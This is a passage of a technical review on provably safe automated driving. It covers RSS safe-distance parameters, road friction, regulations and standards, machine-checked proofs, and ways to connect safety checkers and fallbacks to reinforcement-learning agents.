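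Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameter values. These values determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about everyone else, so choosing them is partly a decision about acceptable risk. Common values would also prevent a company from shortening its following distances simply by assuming that other cars drive more gently. The researchers would allow different values for robotic and human-driven cars, and for wet, icy or snowy roads. Mobileye later made a softer proposal, that industry and standards bodies agree on the values, probably with help from regulators.

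A regulator would still have to find a defensible value for maximum braking. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 g (9.8 m/s²). They doubt that this limit holds for every vehicle on public roads, because owners fit better brakes and tyres, and some tyre materials grip the road with a force greater than the car's weight. A law could limit how hard new cars brake, but those cars would then take longer to stop and might crash more often in other situations.

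Recorded traffic can't settle the value of b_f either, because the hardest braking is rare. Suppose one hard stop in 10,000 exceeds 8 m/s². A set of 10,000 independent recorded hard stops then has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case an engineer who used the highest recorded value as the limit would set b_f too low. Koopman and colleagues argue more generally that if a "worst case" holds only with some probability, using it as a fixed bound hides the problem.

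### Friction, slopes and curves

Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake. The maximum friction force is the coefficient of friction μ times the force that presses the car onto the road. On a level road this force is the car's weight, so the car can't brake harder than μ·g, where g is 9.8 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s² requires a μ of at least 0.61, and if μ is 0.3 the limit is about 3 m/s².

A slope affects this limit twice. It slightly reduces the force that presses the car onto the road, and downhill, gravity also pulls the car forward. On a slope of angle θ, the greatest possible deceleration downhill is:

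b = g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ)

A 5% downhill gradient reduces braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². If this affects both vehicles in the reference case, the safe distance rises from 39.1 m to 42.5 m. If the lead vehicle has already reached level road, the safe distance rises to 46.2 m. On ice with a μ of 0.1, a car on a 10% downhill gradient can't slow down.

In a curve, the tyres also have to supply the sideways force that turns the car. If they can push equally hard in every direction, the braking left over at speed v on a curve of radius R is:

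b = √((μ·g)² − (v²/R)²)

At 30 m/s, a curve with a radius of 250 m uses 3.6 m/s² of a car's grip. A car with 6 m/s² of grip therefore has 4.8 m/s² left for braking at first, and more as it slows. If the car has only 3 m/s² of grip, a curve with a radius of 300 m uses all of it at the same speed, so the car can't brake without sliding out of its path. Banking also affects grip, because it can press the car harder or less hard onto the road, depending on which way the road tilts.

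### When only one of the cars is on the slippery patch

Suppose that the ego vehicle in the reference case can brake at only 3 m/s² because its tyres are on a slippery patch, while the lead vehicle still brakes at 8 m/s² on dry road. The ego vehicle needs 160.2 m to stop from 31 m/s, and the safe distance becomes:

15.25 + 160.17 − 56.25 = 119.2 m

If both vehicles can brake at only 3 m/s², the lead vehicle needs 150 m to stop, and the safe distance is 25.4 m. The first distance is therefore so long because the two vehicles have different grip. A checker that lowered b_r on a wet road but kept b_f at its dry value would require very long gaps. If it lowered both to the same value, it would require shorter gaps than on a dry road.

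The second result assumes that both vehicles brake equally hard, although on the dry road the ego vehicle could brake only three quarters as hard as the lead vehicle. If the slippery road instead halves both dry-road values, to 3 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 4 m/s² for the lead vehicle, the safe distance is 62.9 m. Tyres differ on ice as they do on dry asphalt, so a designer has no reason to assume equal braking in bad weather.

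The figure of 119.2 m is also a worst case because it assumes that the ego vehicle has poor grip all the way to a standstill, even on the stretch where the lead vehicle braked at 8 m/s². This can happen when the two cars' wheels follow slightly different lines. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead vehicle that brakes in cleared tyre tracks in the snow while the vehicle behind, a little to one side, has its tyres on ice. Faulty tyres or brakes on the ego vehicle can have the same effect. If both cars follow the same line and the slippery patch ends where the lead vehicle starts to brake, the ego vehicle regains its full 6 m/s² partway through its stop, and 62.9 m is enough.

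A car with no information about the patch keeps the usual 39.1 m. If it can then brake at only 3 m/s², it hits the lead vehicle after 3.5 s at a speed difference of 20 m/s. An average friction value for the road, such as one from a weather service, doesn't prevent this, because the outcome depends on the surface under each tyre during those few seconds.

### Dividing the operational design domain into small regions

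A single set of worst-case values for all roads and weather would make a car unusable. Koopman and colleagues calculate that a car at 25 m/s with ice under its tyres needs more than half a kilometre behind a vehicle on a good surface, and other road users would hardly tolerate such a gap on a warm summer day. They propose dividing the operational design domain, the conditions for which the system is designed, into many small regions called micro operational design domains. Each has its own strict limits on factors such as braking, slope and surface. The designer uses the worst values allowed in each region to compute the safe distance there.

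They illustrate this with a grid of braking ranges. Both vehicles drive at 25 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, and the ego vehicle may accelerate at 0.3 g while it responds. Part of the grid is shown here, with braking in multiples of g:

| Lead vehicle's braking | Ego vehicle 0.05–0.1 g | Ego vehicle 0.3–0.4 g | Ego vehicle 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 m | 68.2 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
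| Above 1 g | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

Each cell combines the weakest braking in the ego vehicle's range with the strongest in the lead vehicle's. The last row sets no upper limit on the lead vehicle's braking, so its distances are for a lead vehicle that stops instantly. If a car is known to be on dry, level road behind an ordinary vehicle, it can use 40.5 m instead of a distance that allows for ice.

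The software moves between regions as conditions change. If none of them applies, the car enters a defensive region, where it would usually stop. Koopman and colleagues suggest spending most engineering effort on common conditions, such as a flat, dry divided highway at 54–56 mph, and covering rare ones with broad, cautious regions. A company could start with a car that drives below 20 km/h in most circumstances and add faster regions as it tests them. Engineers can also check the calculation by reproducing each region's worst case on a test track.

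This still leaves uncertainty about the road, because the proof holds only within a region and the car may have selected the wrong one. Koopman and colleagues would base that selection on probabilities that take the context into account. For instance, near-freezing temperatures after rain should put the car into a region that allows for ice patches, even if its sensors have detected none. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of these transitions to future work. They also require that the car be able to observe the difference between two regions, which is hard for friction because a slippery patch may be detectable only when the tyres begin to slip.

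The car also has to change regions early. Suppose it follows the lead vehicle at 39.1 m on a dry road, and a bridge ahead may be icy enough to limit its braking to 3 m/s² all the way to a stop. If the car changes region at the start of the bridge, its gap is 80 m too short. It could instead slow to 25 m/s before the bridge at a gentle 1 m/s², while the lead vehicle continues at 30 m/s. At the lower speed, the safe distance is 69.2 m, and the car reaches that gap after 8.5 s. It would have to start slowing about 225 m before the bridge.

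### Human following distances and road capacity

The same values also determine how many cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 m long, drives at 30 m/s and keeps exactly the safe distance d, a lane carries 108,000/(d + 5) cars an hour. This is an upper limit, because some gaps in real traffic are longer than necessary.

| Values used, with both vehicles at 30 m/s | Safe distance | Most cars per lane per hour |
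|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 39.1 m | 2,450 |
| Lead vehicle brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 50.3 m | 1,950 |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² | 55.1 m | 1,800 |
| Response time of 1 s | 60.1 m | 1,660 |
| Hasuo's example values, with comfortable braking | 69.9 m | 1,440 |
| Lead vehicle's braking unlimited | 95.3 m | 1,080 |
| Ego vehicle at 3 m/s², lead vehicle at 8 m/s² | 119.2 m | 870 |

Whether human drivers keep the RSS distance depends on which row of parameter values is used. A lane that carries 2,000 cars an hour at 30 m/s has an average gap of 49 m. That average satisfies the reference values, but many drivers must be closer than the 69.9 m that comfortable braking requires. Koopman and colleagues point to a 2019 motorway simulation by Mattas and others that compared RSS with human drivers under various parameter values.

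Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to find which assumptions would make a recorded gap safe. For example, a driver following at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 m has a time gap of 1 s. With the reference values for all other parameters, that gap is safe as long as the lead vehicle brakes at no more than 6.9 m/s². If the response time is changed to 1 s, the limit drops to 5.2 m/s². Because many combinations of values are compatible with the same gap, researchers fitting the formula to recorded driving have to set some values in advance, usually by measuring response times separately.

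Even a good fit shows what drivers accept, which may differ from what is safe. Most drivers have never had to stop behind a car braking at 8 m/s², so a gap that has worked for years is weak evidence that it would be long enough in that case. Fitted values are more useful for predicting how an automated car will interact with other traffic. If its gaps are much longer than everyone else's, other drivers will probably move into them.

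### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems. These systems drive a car within its lane, without further input from the driver, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The version in force since January 2023 allows lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h.

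Up to 60 km/h, the minimum following distance is the car's speed times a time gap that grows with speed. For cars and light vans, the time gap rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, where the distance is 26.7 m. Buses and heavier goods vehicles need 2.4 s at 60 km/h, or 40 m. The distance never falls below 2 m for light vehicles. Above 60 km/h, which includes the reference case at 108 km/h, the regulation gives no figure, and the system must keep the minimum distance required by the country in which it drives. According to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, an expert from Korea explained in 2021 that traffic rules governed the time gaps, while the decelerations in the regulation came from an older UN regulation on brakes.

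A separate paragraph goes further than the table by requiring the system to avoid a collision with a lead vehicle that brakes with its full performance, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left too short a gap. The paragraph sets no limit like b_f, so the manufacturer has to allow for however hard the lead vehicle can brake. On a dry road, the distances in the table are long enough for this. At 60 km/h, with the reference response time and acceleration, a gap of 26.7 m is enough behind a lead vehicle braking at 10 m/s² if the ego vehicle brakes at 4.9 m/s² or more. But if the ego vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s² and the lead vehicle at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 43.3 m. The regulation requires the system to adapt its speed to bad weather but doesn't specify by how much.

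The regulation classes a collision risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid the crash, and the system performs an emergency manoeuvre only in that case. The regulation's cut-in condition corresponds to a car that responds after 0.35 s and then brakes at 6 m/s², the reference value for b_r. GlobalAutoRegs records an amendment that applies a minimum braking performance of 5 m/s² to buses and heavier lorries.

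Later amendments have concentrated on other matters, and none of the summaries cited here mentions the following distance. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises four supplements that the UN adopted between 2023 and 2025, which deal with data recording, references to other regulations, electromagnetic interference, restarting the system and lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records that in May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed, among other things, that manufacturers report critical incidents to the approval authority. In September 2026 the responsible UN working party supported a change to the rules on safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

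### What IEEE 2846 lists

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, covers what an automated car may assume about other road users. It lists the quantities a designer must limit but doesn't set numbers for them, so it doesn't provide a value for b_f.

According to slides that IEEE (2022) presented three months before publication, the standard lists a minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour for each common driving scenario. It defines such behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". When the ego vehicle drives behind another road user, the only assumption is a maximum for that road user's braking. When the ego vehicle also has someone behind it, the list adds the follower's maximum acceleration, minimum braking and maximum response time, which correspond to a, b_r and ρ in the RSS formula. For a road user alongside, the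 list has limits on sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time.

The slides give two precedents for putting numbers into law. Regulation No. 157 sets a 5 m/s² threshold for emergency manoeuvres. A German rule allows an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², the value that gives 50.3 m in the reference case. According to the slides, these were the only such assumptions in regulation at the time.

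A companion review of 30 technical documents collects measured values, and the slides include an extract. Pedestrian speeds at junctions range from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running, roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinters. A car that allowed for 12.4 m/s at every crossing would make very slow progress, so the designer still has to decide how often a speed must occur to count as credible.

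The standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, according to *WG*, the web page of its IEEE working group. A company can therefore follow IEEE 2846 and still choose a b_f that is too low.

Two later documents extend it. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment, IEEE 2846a, which covers additional scenarios and road users. The approved draft was already on sale, and the formal version was due that summer. The other document, IEEE 3321, is a recommended practice published in April 2025 that deals with the step the original standard left open. It describes ways to find reasonably foreseeable values for a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds, and validate the choice by analysing how the safety model then behaves (IEEE, 2024). A designer could apply this to b_f by running the checker with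 8 and then with 10 m/s², and comparing how often the car would have been too close and how much longer its gaps became.

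## Proving that keeping lane and distance stays safe

The safe-distance formula covers one emergency from one starting point. A fallback also has to be available after every later decision the policy makes. Researchers prove this by induction, showing that the car starts out safe and that if it is safe at one decision, it will still be safe at the next.

### The argument in general

A state is safe if starting the fallback from it never leads to a collision, whatever other road users do within the assumed limits. The proof has three parts.

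1. The car begins in a safe state, for instance parked.
2. The checker approves an action only if the car can't collide while carrying it out and is certain to be in a safe state at the end.
3. If no action passes, the car carries out the fallback. It was in a safe state at that moment, so the fallback works, and it stays in safe states along the way because the rest of the fallback is still available.

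In either of the last two cases, a safe state at one decision leads to a safe state at the next, so the car is safe at every decision. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it still holds when a badly trained policy makes the car slow or jerky.

Hasuo states a version of this as a theorem about RSS. A drive is free of collisions if, at every moment, either a safety condition holds or the car is carrying out a response that it began while the matching condition held. Each pair of condition and response covers a single driving scenario, such as following another car in one lane. Hasuo expects that writing pairs for all of driving would take an enormous effort. Until someone does, the guarantee applies only to the scenarios already covered.

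### Dangerous moments and the proper response

In RSS, a moment is dangerous if the gap between two cars is shorter than the safe distance. From the first dangerous moment, the rear car must carry out the "proper response". During the response time ρ, it must not accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped.

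Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. They divide the drive into stretches:

- A car that hasn't started moving can't hit anyone from behind, and the rule forbids it to set off in a dangerous situation. The drive therefore begins at a safe moment.
- No collision can happen while the gap is safe, because the gap has to become dangerous first.
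- When it does become dangerous, it has only just reached the safe distance. By definition, that is enough for the proper response to end in a standstill without contact.
- The dangerous stretch ends when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car waits for a safe gap. In both cases the next stretch starts from a safe moment, and the argument repeats.

The gap is usually dangerous only briefly. Suppose the ego vehicle in the reference case follows at 39.1 m and the lead vehicle slows gently, at 2 m/s². If the ego vehicle holds its speed for 0.5 s and then brakes at 6 m/s², the gap is safe again after less than 0.2 s of braking. But the lead vehicle is still slowing, so the gap soon becomes dangerous again. A car that stayed right at the limit would brake in short bursts, which is safe but unpleasant for the passengers.

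The front car also has a duty not to brake harder than b_f while the car behind is too close. This applies to the ego vehicle whenever another vehicle is following it, so a fallback that always brakes as hard as possible can break the rule. Suppose a follower with the reference values drives 39.1 m behind the ego vehicle, both at 30 m/s, and the ego vehicle brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8. In the worst case, the follower needs 6.3 m more to stop than it has and hits the stopped ego vehicle at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h).

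When several vehicles are nearby, the ego vehicle computes an acceleration limit for each one and applies the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this works only because none of the rules requires a car to speed up. If a front car also had to accelerate away from someone approaching fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate for one vehicle and brake for another, and the proof would need a different method.

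### The three defaults against the proof

*Slow Down, Move Over* provides a convenient test for a fallback. Its proof uses a condition that has to hold at every moment of the drive, including the dangerous ones. If both cars braked now, the ego vehicle at b_r and the lead vehicle at b_f, the ego vehicle must stop behind the lead vehicle. In terms of the gap:

gap ≥ v_r²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

With both cars at 30 m/s, this is 18.75 m. The safe distance is 39.1 m, which leaves a reserve of 20.3 m. The worst permitted behaviour uses up exactly this reserve in one response time.

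Holding speed fails the test. If the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle stays at 30 m/s, the reserve shrinks by 30 m every second and is gone after 0.68 s. After one second, the lead vehicle has slowed to 22 m/s and the gap has fallen from 39.1 m to 35.1 m, but the safe distance for these speeds is 65.1 m. The ego vehicle would need 44.8 m even if it could brake instantly at 6 m/s². If it takes another 0.5 s to respond, it hits the lead vehicle 3.6 s after the lead vehicle began braking, while driving 16 m/s faster. Holding speed is still acceptable for a fraction of a second, as long as the checker runs again in time.

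Following the safe-distance rule satisfies RSS because the ego vehicle drives normally while the gap is safe and performs the proper response when it isn't. Braking to a stop also satisfies RSS with respect to the vehicle ahead, because RSS allows the ego vehicle to continue the proper response after braking is no longer required. The proof rules out a rear collision only if the vehicle behind keeps its own safe distance.

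### The decision interval belongs in the response time

The response time in the formula starts when the lead vehicle brakes. If the checker runs once a second, it may not check the gap until almost a second later, and the car then still needs its usual 0.5 s to respond. *Slow Down, Move Over* makes this explicit in its machine-checked model, where ρ is also the longest time between two decisions.

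For an agent that decides once a second, ρ is therefore 1.5 s, and the safe distance in the reference case becomes:

45 + 2.25 + 33²/(2 × 6) − 56.25 = 81.8 m

That is a time gap of 2.7 s. An example shows that the longer distance is enough. Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s with a gap of 81.8 m when the agent chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s², and at that instant the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². One second later, the ego vehicle is driving at 32 m/s, the lead vehicle at 22 m/s, and the gap is 76.8 m. This is exactly the safe distance for these speeds with the ordinary response time of 0.5 s, so the checker starts the fallback at the last moment when it can still prevent a collision.

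Shorter intervals reduce the required gap. With the city-driving agent's interval of 0.4 s, the gap must be 55.8 m. A designer can also have the gap checked more often than the policy chooses a manoeuvre. Checking every 0.1 s reduces the required gap to 43.2 m, but the fallback must then be able to interrupt a manoeuvre in progress. Forbidding acceleration throughout also helps, reducing the gap for the one-second agent to 63.8 m.

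This mistake is easy to make in a track test. The wait for the next decision ranges from zero to the full decision interval, depending on when the lead vehicle brakes, so a few runs may miss the worst case.

### What "keep lane" adds

So far the cars could only move along the lane. On a road with several lanes, RSS adds a safe distance to the side. It assumes that two neighbouring cars accelerate towards each other at up to a_lat during the response time, and then reduce their sideways speed at b_lat or more. If u is a car's sideways speed towards its neighbour, zero or more, the car moves sideways by at most:

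s(u) = u·ρ + ½·a_lat·ρ² + (u + a_lat·ρ)²/(2·b_lat)

The safe lateral distance is the sum for both cars plus a small margin μ:

d_lat = μ + s(u_1) + s(u_2)

RSS includes the margin because no car drives perfectly straight. If a car drifts but returns to its line before it has moved μ/2 away, its sideways speed counts as zero.

With illustrative values of 0.5 s for the response time, 0.2 m/s² for a_lat, 0.8 m/s² for b_lat and 0.1 m for μ, two cars that both drive straight need only 0.16 m between them. If the neighbour drifts towards the ego vehicle at 0.5 m/s, the required distance grows to 0.63 m, and at 1 m/s to 1.41 m. Two cars 1.9 m wide, centred in adjacent 3.75 m lanes, are 1.85 m apart, so a neighbour that drifts over at 1 m/s makes the situation dangerous well before it reaches the lane line.

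Cars can collide only if they are too close both along the lane and laterally, so under RSS a moment is dangerous only if both distances are too short. The response depends on which distance became too short last. When one car follows another, that is the distance along the lane, and the rear car brakes. When two cars are side by side, it is the lateral distance, and both must stop moving towards each other. If the ego vehicle is keeping its lane, its lateral speed is already zero, so only the neighbour has to respond.

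The guarantee is weaker for several lanes than for a single lane, where the lead vehicle only had to stay within its braking limit and not reverse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proof for several lanes assumes that every car responds properly at all times. If a neighbouring car keeps moving closer, it can hit the ego vehicle even when the ego vehicle is not at fault.

In such cases, the RSS duty to avoid accidents where possible requires the ego vehicle to look for an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or moving over, that would prevent a collision if the neighbouring vehicle continues its current behaviour. If the ego vehicle is boxed in on every side, there may be no such manoeuvre.

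### The premises

Written out in full, the proof for keeping lane and distance relies on the following premises.

| Premise | What the proof needs it for |
|---|---|
| The drive begins with a safe gap, and the ego vehicle never sets off in a dangerous one | The first step of the induction |
| The ego vehicle accelerates at no more than a and starts braking within ρ, including the wait for the next decision | The reserve lasts until the brakes act |
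| The ego vehicle brakes at b_r or harder until the gap is safe or it has stopped | Its stopping point |
| The lead vehicle brakes at no more than b_f and doesn't reverse | The lead vehicle's stopping point |
| b_r is smaller than b_f, or the checker uses the exact calculation for better brakes | The gap is smallest at the start or at the end |
| The ego vehicle knows the gap and both speeds | It recognises the dangerous moment |
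| The cars move as the formula describes, with brakes that reach b_r by the end of ρ | The distances are right |
| Nobody enters the gap at less than the safe distance | The induction continues with the new lead vehicle |
| Neighbours stay within a_lat and b_lat and respond properly | The lateral distance is enough |
| The lead vehicle keeps a safe distance from anything it hides | It doesn't swerve away from a stationary car at the last moment |

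A designer can test or enforce the proof's premises about the ego vehicle, but no change to the car can make the assumptions about other people's behaviour true.

The last premise of RSS is that the ego vehicle may assume the lead vehicle is driving properly and would already be slowing for any hidden obstacle. Without this assumption, the ego vehicle would have to follow at 95.3 m, the distance it keeps behind a stationary vehicle.

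### Invariably safe states

A checker that verifies only the planned trajectory can also miss a collision that happens after the plan ends. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and a stationary queue is 100 m ahead. A three-second plan to hold speed covers 90 m without a collision, so a check of the plan alone would approve it. The car is then 10 m from the queue but needs 75 m to stop with full braking at 6 m/s². Even if it starts braking immediately, it hits the queue about a third of a second later at 28 m/s.

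Like any planner that looks only a few seconds ahead, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* has to rule out plans that end in a state where the car will crash whatever it does next. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) describes these states by their usual name, inevitable collision states. Its planner limits the probability of a collision and relies on frequent replanning, which supports a weaker safety claim than strictly excluding these states would.

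The proof requires every plan to end in an invariably safe state, one from which the car can stay safe. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) adds that the car must already have a strategy for staying safe from there, whatever other road users do, so that it doesn't have to find one in an emergency.

Ideally, a checker would use the largest possible set of such states, so that it rejects as few actions as possible. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) obtains this set by computing which states are safe for a limited time and extending that time to infinity. For a robot heading straight for a wall, the best action is to brake as hard as possible, so a state is safe if the distance to the wall is at least the robot's braking distance. A car with a free lane beside it might also be able to swerve,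 so it could be safe at a shorter distance. In general traffic, though, the full calculation is a game with no time limit against every other driver, and *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving* calls it intractable.

The city-driving agent therefore uses a smaller set that is quick to compute. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, count a state as safe if the car is within the speed limit and at least the safe distance behind every position that set-based prediction allows for the vehicles ahead. If s is the ego vehicle's position along the lane, s_j the predicted position of vehicle j, and Δ_safe the safe distance to it at speed v, the condition is:

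s ≤ s_j − Δ_safe for every vehicle j ahead

Every state of a planned trajectory, including its attached fail-safe manoeuvre, must meet the condition. For a lane change, the car must meet it with respect to the lead vehicle in its current lane and also be safe with respect to every vehicle in the new lane. The set excludes states from which only a swerve could avoid a collision, so the checker rejects some harmless actions. The researchers accepted this because a learning agent needs an enormous number of checks.

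Requiring every plan to end at a standstill is the simplest safe rule, but it is too strict for fast traffic. With three-second plans and braking of 6 m/s², the car could never drive faster than 18 m/s (65 km/h). *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) rejects the rule for this reason and instead requires plans to end in a region from which the car can brake without a collision. The planner can then extend its last plan with that braking manoeuvre, so it always has a valid plan.

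Some papers assume, rather than prove, that the car stays safe after its plan ends. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) assumes that a fallback such as controlled braking will keep it safe, and that human drivers won't act irrationally enough to prevent this. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) treats a stopped car as safe, and as not responsible if others run into it. That is reasonable in a parking lot, but a car stopped on a motorway can still be hit, even if it isn't legally at fault.

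### What machine-checked proofs cover

A proof on paper can contain mistakes that its readers miss. The problem with strong brakes that Koopman and colleagues found, and the similar one that Lücken found in the Gipps model, show how easily an unsafe distance rule can appear safe. In 2022 Hasuo noted that nobody had yet put the existing proofs for RSS rules into a form that a computer could check, and recommended the program KeYmaera X for this.

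*Slow Down, Move Over* did this a year later for movement along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a tool that checks proofs about systems in which software makes decisions at intervals while a physical process runs continuously. The model lets both cars choose any acceleration within their limits whenever the gap is safe, so the result covers every policy that respects those limits. The proof shows that the condition on stopping points holds through each cycle, first for free driving and then for the proper response.

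The program handled the second case easily, but the first was too complicated to finish automatically in reasonable time, so the researchers split it into smaller claims by comparing the condition with the safe-distance formula term by term. They also had to state b_r < b_f as an explicit precondition, so it can't be overlooked. A separate theorem covers two cars driving towards each other in one lane. With the reference values, two cars each travelling at 30 m/s need 190.7 m between them.

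The paper then proves that a particular controller for the free-driving phase, which always accelerates as hard as the rule allows, is a special case of the verified model. It also proves that translating the controller into Python adds no new behaviour, but this second proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

The model does not cover sideways motion. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can swing from left to right without pausing, and the researchers left this case to future work. The lateral half of "keep lane and distance" therefore depends on the written RSS proof. The model also omits tyre friction, which would require much harder mathematics, and its controller uses the true positions and speeds.

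Verified distance keeping is older than RSS. Loos, Platzer and Nistor verified a cruise control system in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011). A research summary in the Krell Institute's *SPLAT! How to Avoid Bugs while Driving on the Highway* describes it as the first machine-checked proof of its kind for any number of cars on a highway. According to Symbolaris' *Adaptive Cruise Control*, a web page that simulates the system, each car slows down if it isn't following safely and speeds up as soon as it is. Their result covers far more traffic than a two-car proof, but it assumes that every car obeys the rule. *Slow Down, Move Over* notes that a cruise control verified in 2012 already used a formula equivalent to the RSS distance.

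Rizaldi and colleagues verified a checker for the safe-distance rule, and in 2018 published a verified motion planner. A verified checker correctly determines whether any trajectory it receives satisfies the rule. To avoid collisions, a car also needs a controller that executes only trajectories that pass the check, and a fallback for when a trajectory fails.

Other researchers verified or generated the controller itself. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* proves an abstract design safe with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, and then shows that a more detailed controller does only what that design allows. Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016), in *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, translate the standards for cruise control into logical formulas and use software to generate a controller that provably satisfies them. If a standard allows too short a gap, the controller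 can keep that gap and still satisfy the formulas.

### Cruise control that restores the distance after a cut-in

A controller can be safe but very uncomfortable to ride in, as the short, sharp braking at the limit showed. Magdici and Althoff use separate controllers for comfort and safety in *Adaptive Cruise Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Vehicles*. A nominal controller predicts the lead vehicle's motion and follows it comfortably. It aims to keep a safe distance but can't guarantee one, because the prediction may be wrong. A verified safety controller serves as a backup and applies its braking gradually.

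*Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control* (Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek, 2021) extends this design to cut-ins. Designers can replace the nominal controller, including with a learned policy, without changing the proof of the fail-safe controller. Emergency braking increases gradually, and most threats pass before it reaches full strength, so passengers rarely feel its full force. However, gradual braking requires a longer safe distance.

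A cut-in breaks the induction because another vehicle suddenly makes the gap too short. The system must return to a safe state before the induction can continue. The published code, *safe acc*, does this with what Althoff and colleagues call recapturing controllers. The software computes these in advance so that the car doesn't have to work out how to recover its distance while driving.

In the reference case, such a controller has to balance restoring a safe gap quickly against braking gently. A car cuts in 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle while both drive at 30 m/s, and then holds its speed. If the ego vehicle slows at 6 m/s², the gap is safe again after about 0.6 s. At 1 m/s², which most passengers would hardly notice, it takes 2.8 s. By then the ego vehicle has slowed to 27.2 m/s and the gap has grown to 23.9 m, which is enough because the required distance falls quickly as the ego vehicle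 slows.

Until then, the ego vehicle is not guaranteed to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. If the vehicle that cut in brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it has moved in, and the ego vehicle holds its speed for 0.5 s and then brakes at 6 m/s², they collide after 3.3 s with a speed difference of 9.6 m/s. A gentler recovery is more comfortable but prolongs this risk, so the designer has to weigh the two.

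## Connecting the checker and the fallback to the learning agent

The safety proof holds for any policy, so it leaves open how the checker should handle unsafe actions. The checker can remove them before the policy chooses (action masking), replace an unsafe choice with a safe one (action replacement), or move an unsafe choice to the nearest safe action (action projection). *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Krasowski and colleagues, uses these three categories to classify the 47 papers found in its literature search on reinforcement learning with hard guarantees.

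All three methods give an equally strong guarantee, but they differ in how much the checker has to compute and in what the agent learns.

To illustrate the differences, suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s in the middle lane of a motorway. Its policy assigns 50% probability to changing left, 30% to staying in the lane and 20% to changing right. In the left lane, another car follows 25 m behind at the same speed. With the reference values, that car needs a gap of 39.1 m, so the checker rejects the change to the left. The other two actions pass.

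### Masking unsafe actions before the choice

A mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one:

π_safe(a|s) = φ(s,a)·π(a|s) / Σ φ(s,a')·π(a'|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s. The checker's function φ is 1 for a verified action and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all actions a'. In the example, the remaining probabilities add up to 50%, so continuing rises from 30% to 60% and changing right from 20% to 40%, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

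Masking is easy to add when the agent picks from a short list of actions. The agent always carries out the action it chose, so it learns from its own decisions, and the mask doesn't distort how it explores the safe actions. But the checker must verify every action before the agent can choose, so the work grows with the length of the list. If there is only time to verify one or two actions, the agent has little to explore. If no action passes, the formula divides by zero, so a masked agent still needs a fallback.

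An acceleration or steering angle can take any value in a range, so there is no list of actions to mask. Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the full range of actions down to the safe range instead. If the full range is −6 to 6 m/s² and the safe range is −3 to 3 m/s², a proposed 4 m/s² becomes 2 m/s². Their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre, but a car close behind another can only brake safely, not accelerate. If its safe range is −6 to 0 m/s², the only part centred on zero is zero itself, so the mask would stop the agent from braking.

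### Replacing an unsafe choice

With replacement, the policy chooses freely and the checker examines the result:

executed action = a if φ(s,a) = 1, otherwise ψ(s)

The function ψ supplies a verified action for the current state, either the fallback or a random draw from the verified actions. In the example, the policy chooses the left lane half the time, and the checker rejects that choice. In those cases, the fallback keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance. A random draw splits the rejected 50% equally between the two safe actions, so the car continues in 55% of cases and changes right in 45%.

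Replacing an unsafe action with a fallback needs the least computation, because the checker verifies only the action the policy chose. Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option when there is no time to compute the full set of safe actions. But the replacement may have little to do with the policy's goal, and a replacement drawn at random can start a lane change that the policy rated poorly.

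### Projecting to the nearest safe action

Projection changes an unsafe action as little as possible:

executed action = the â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s,â) = 1

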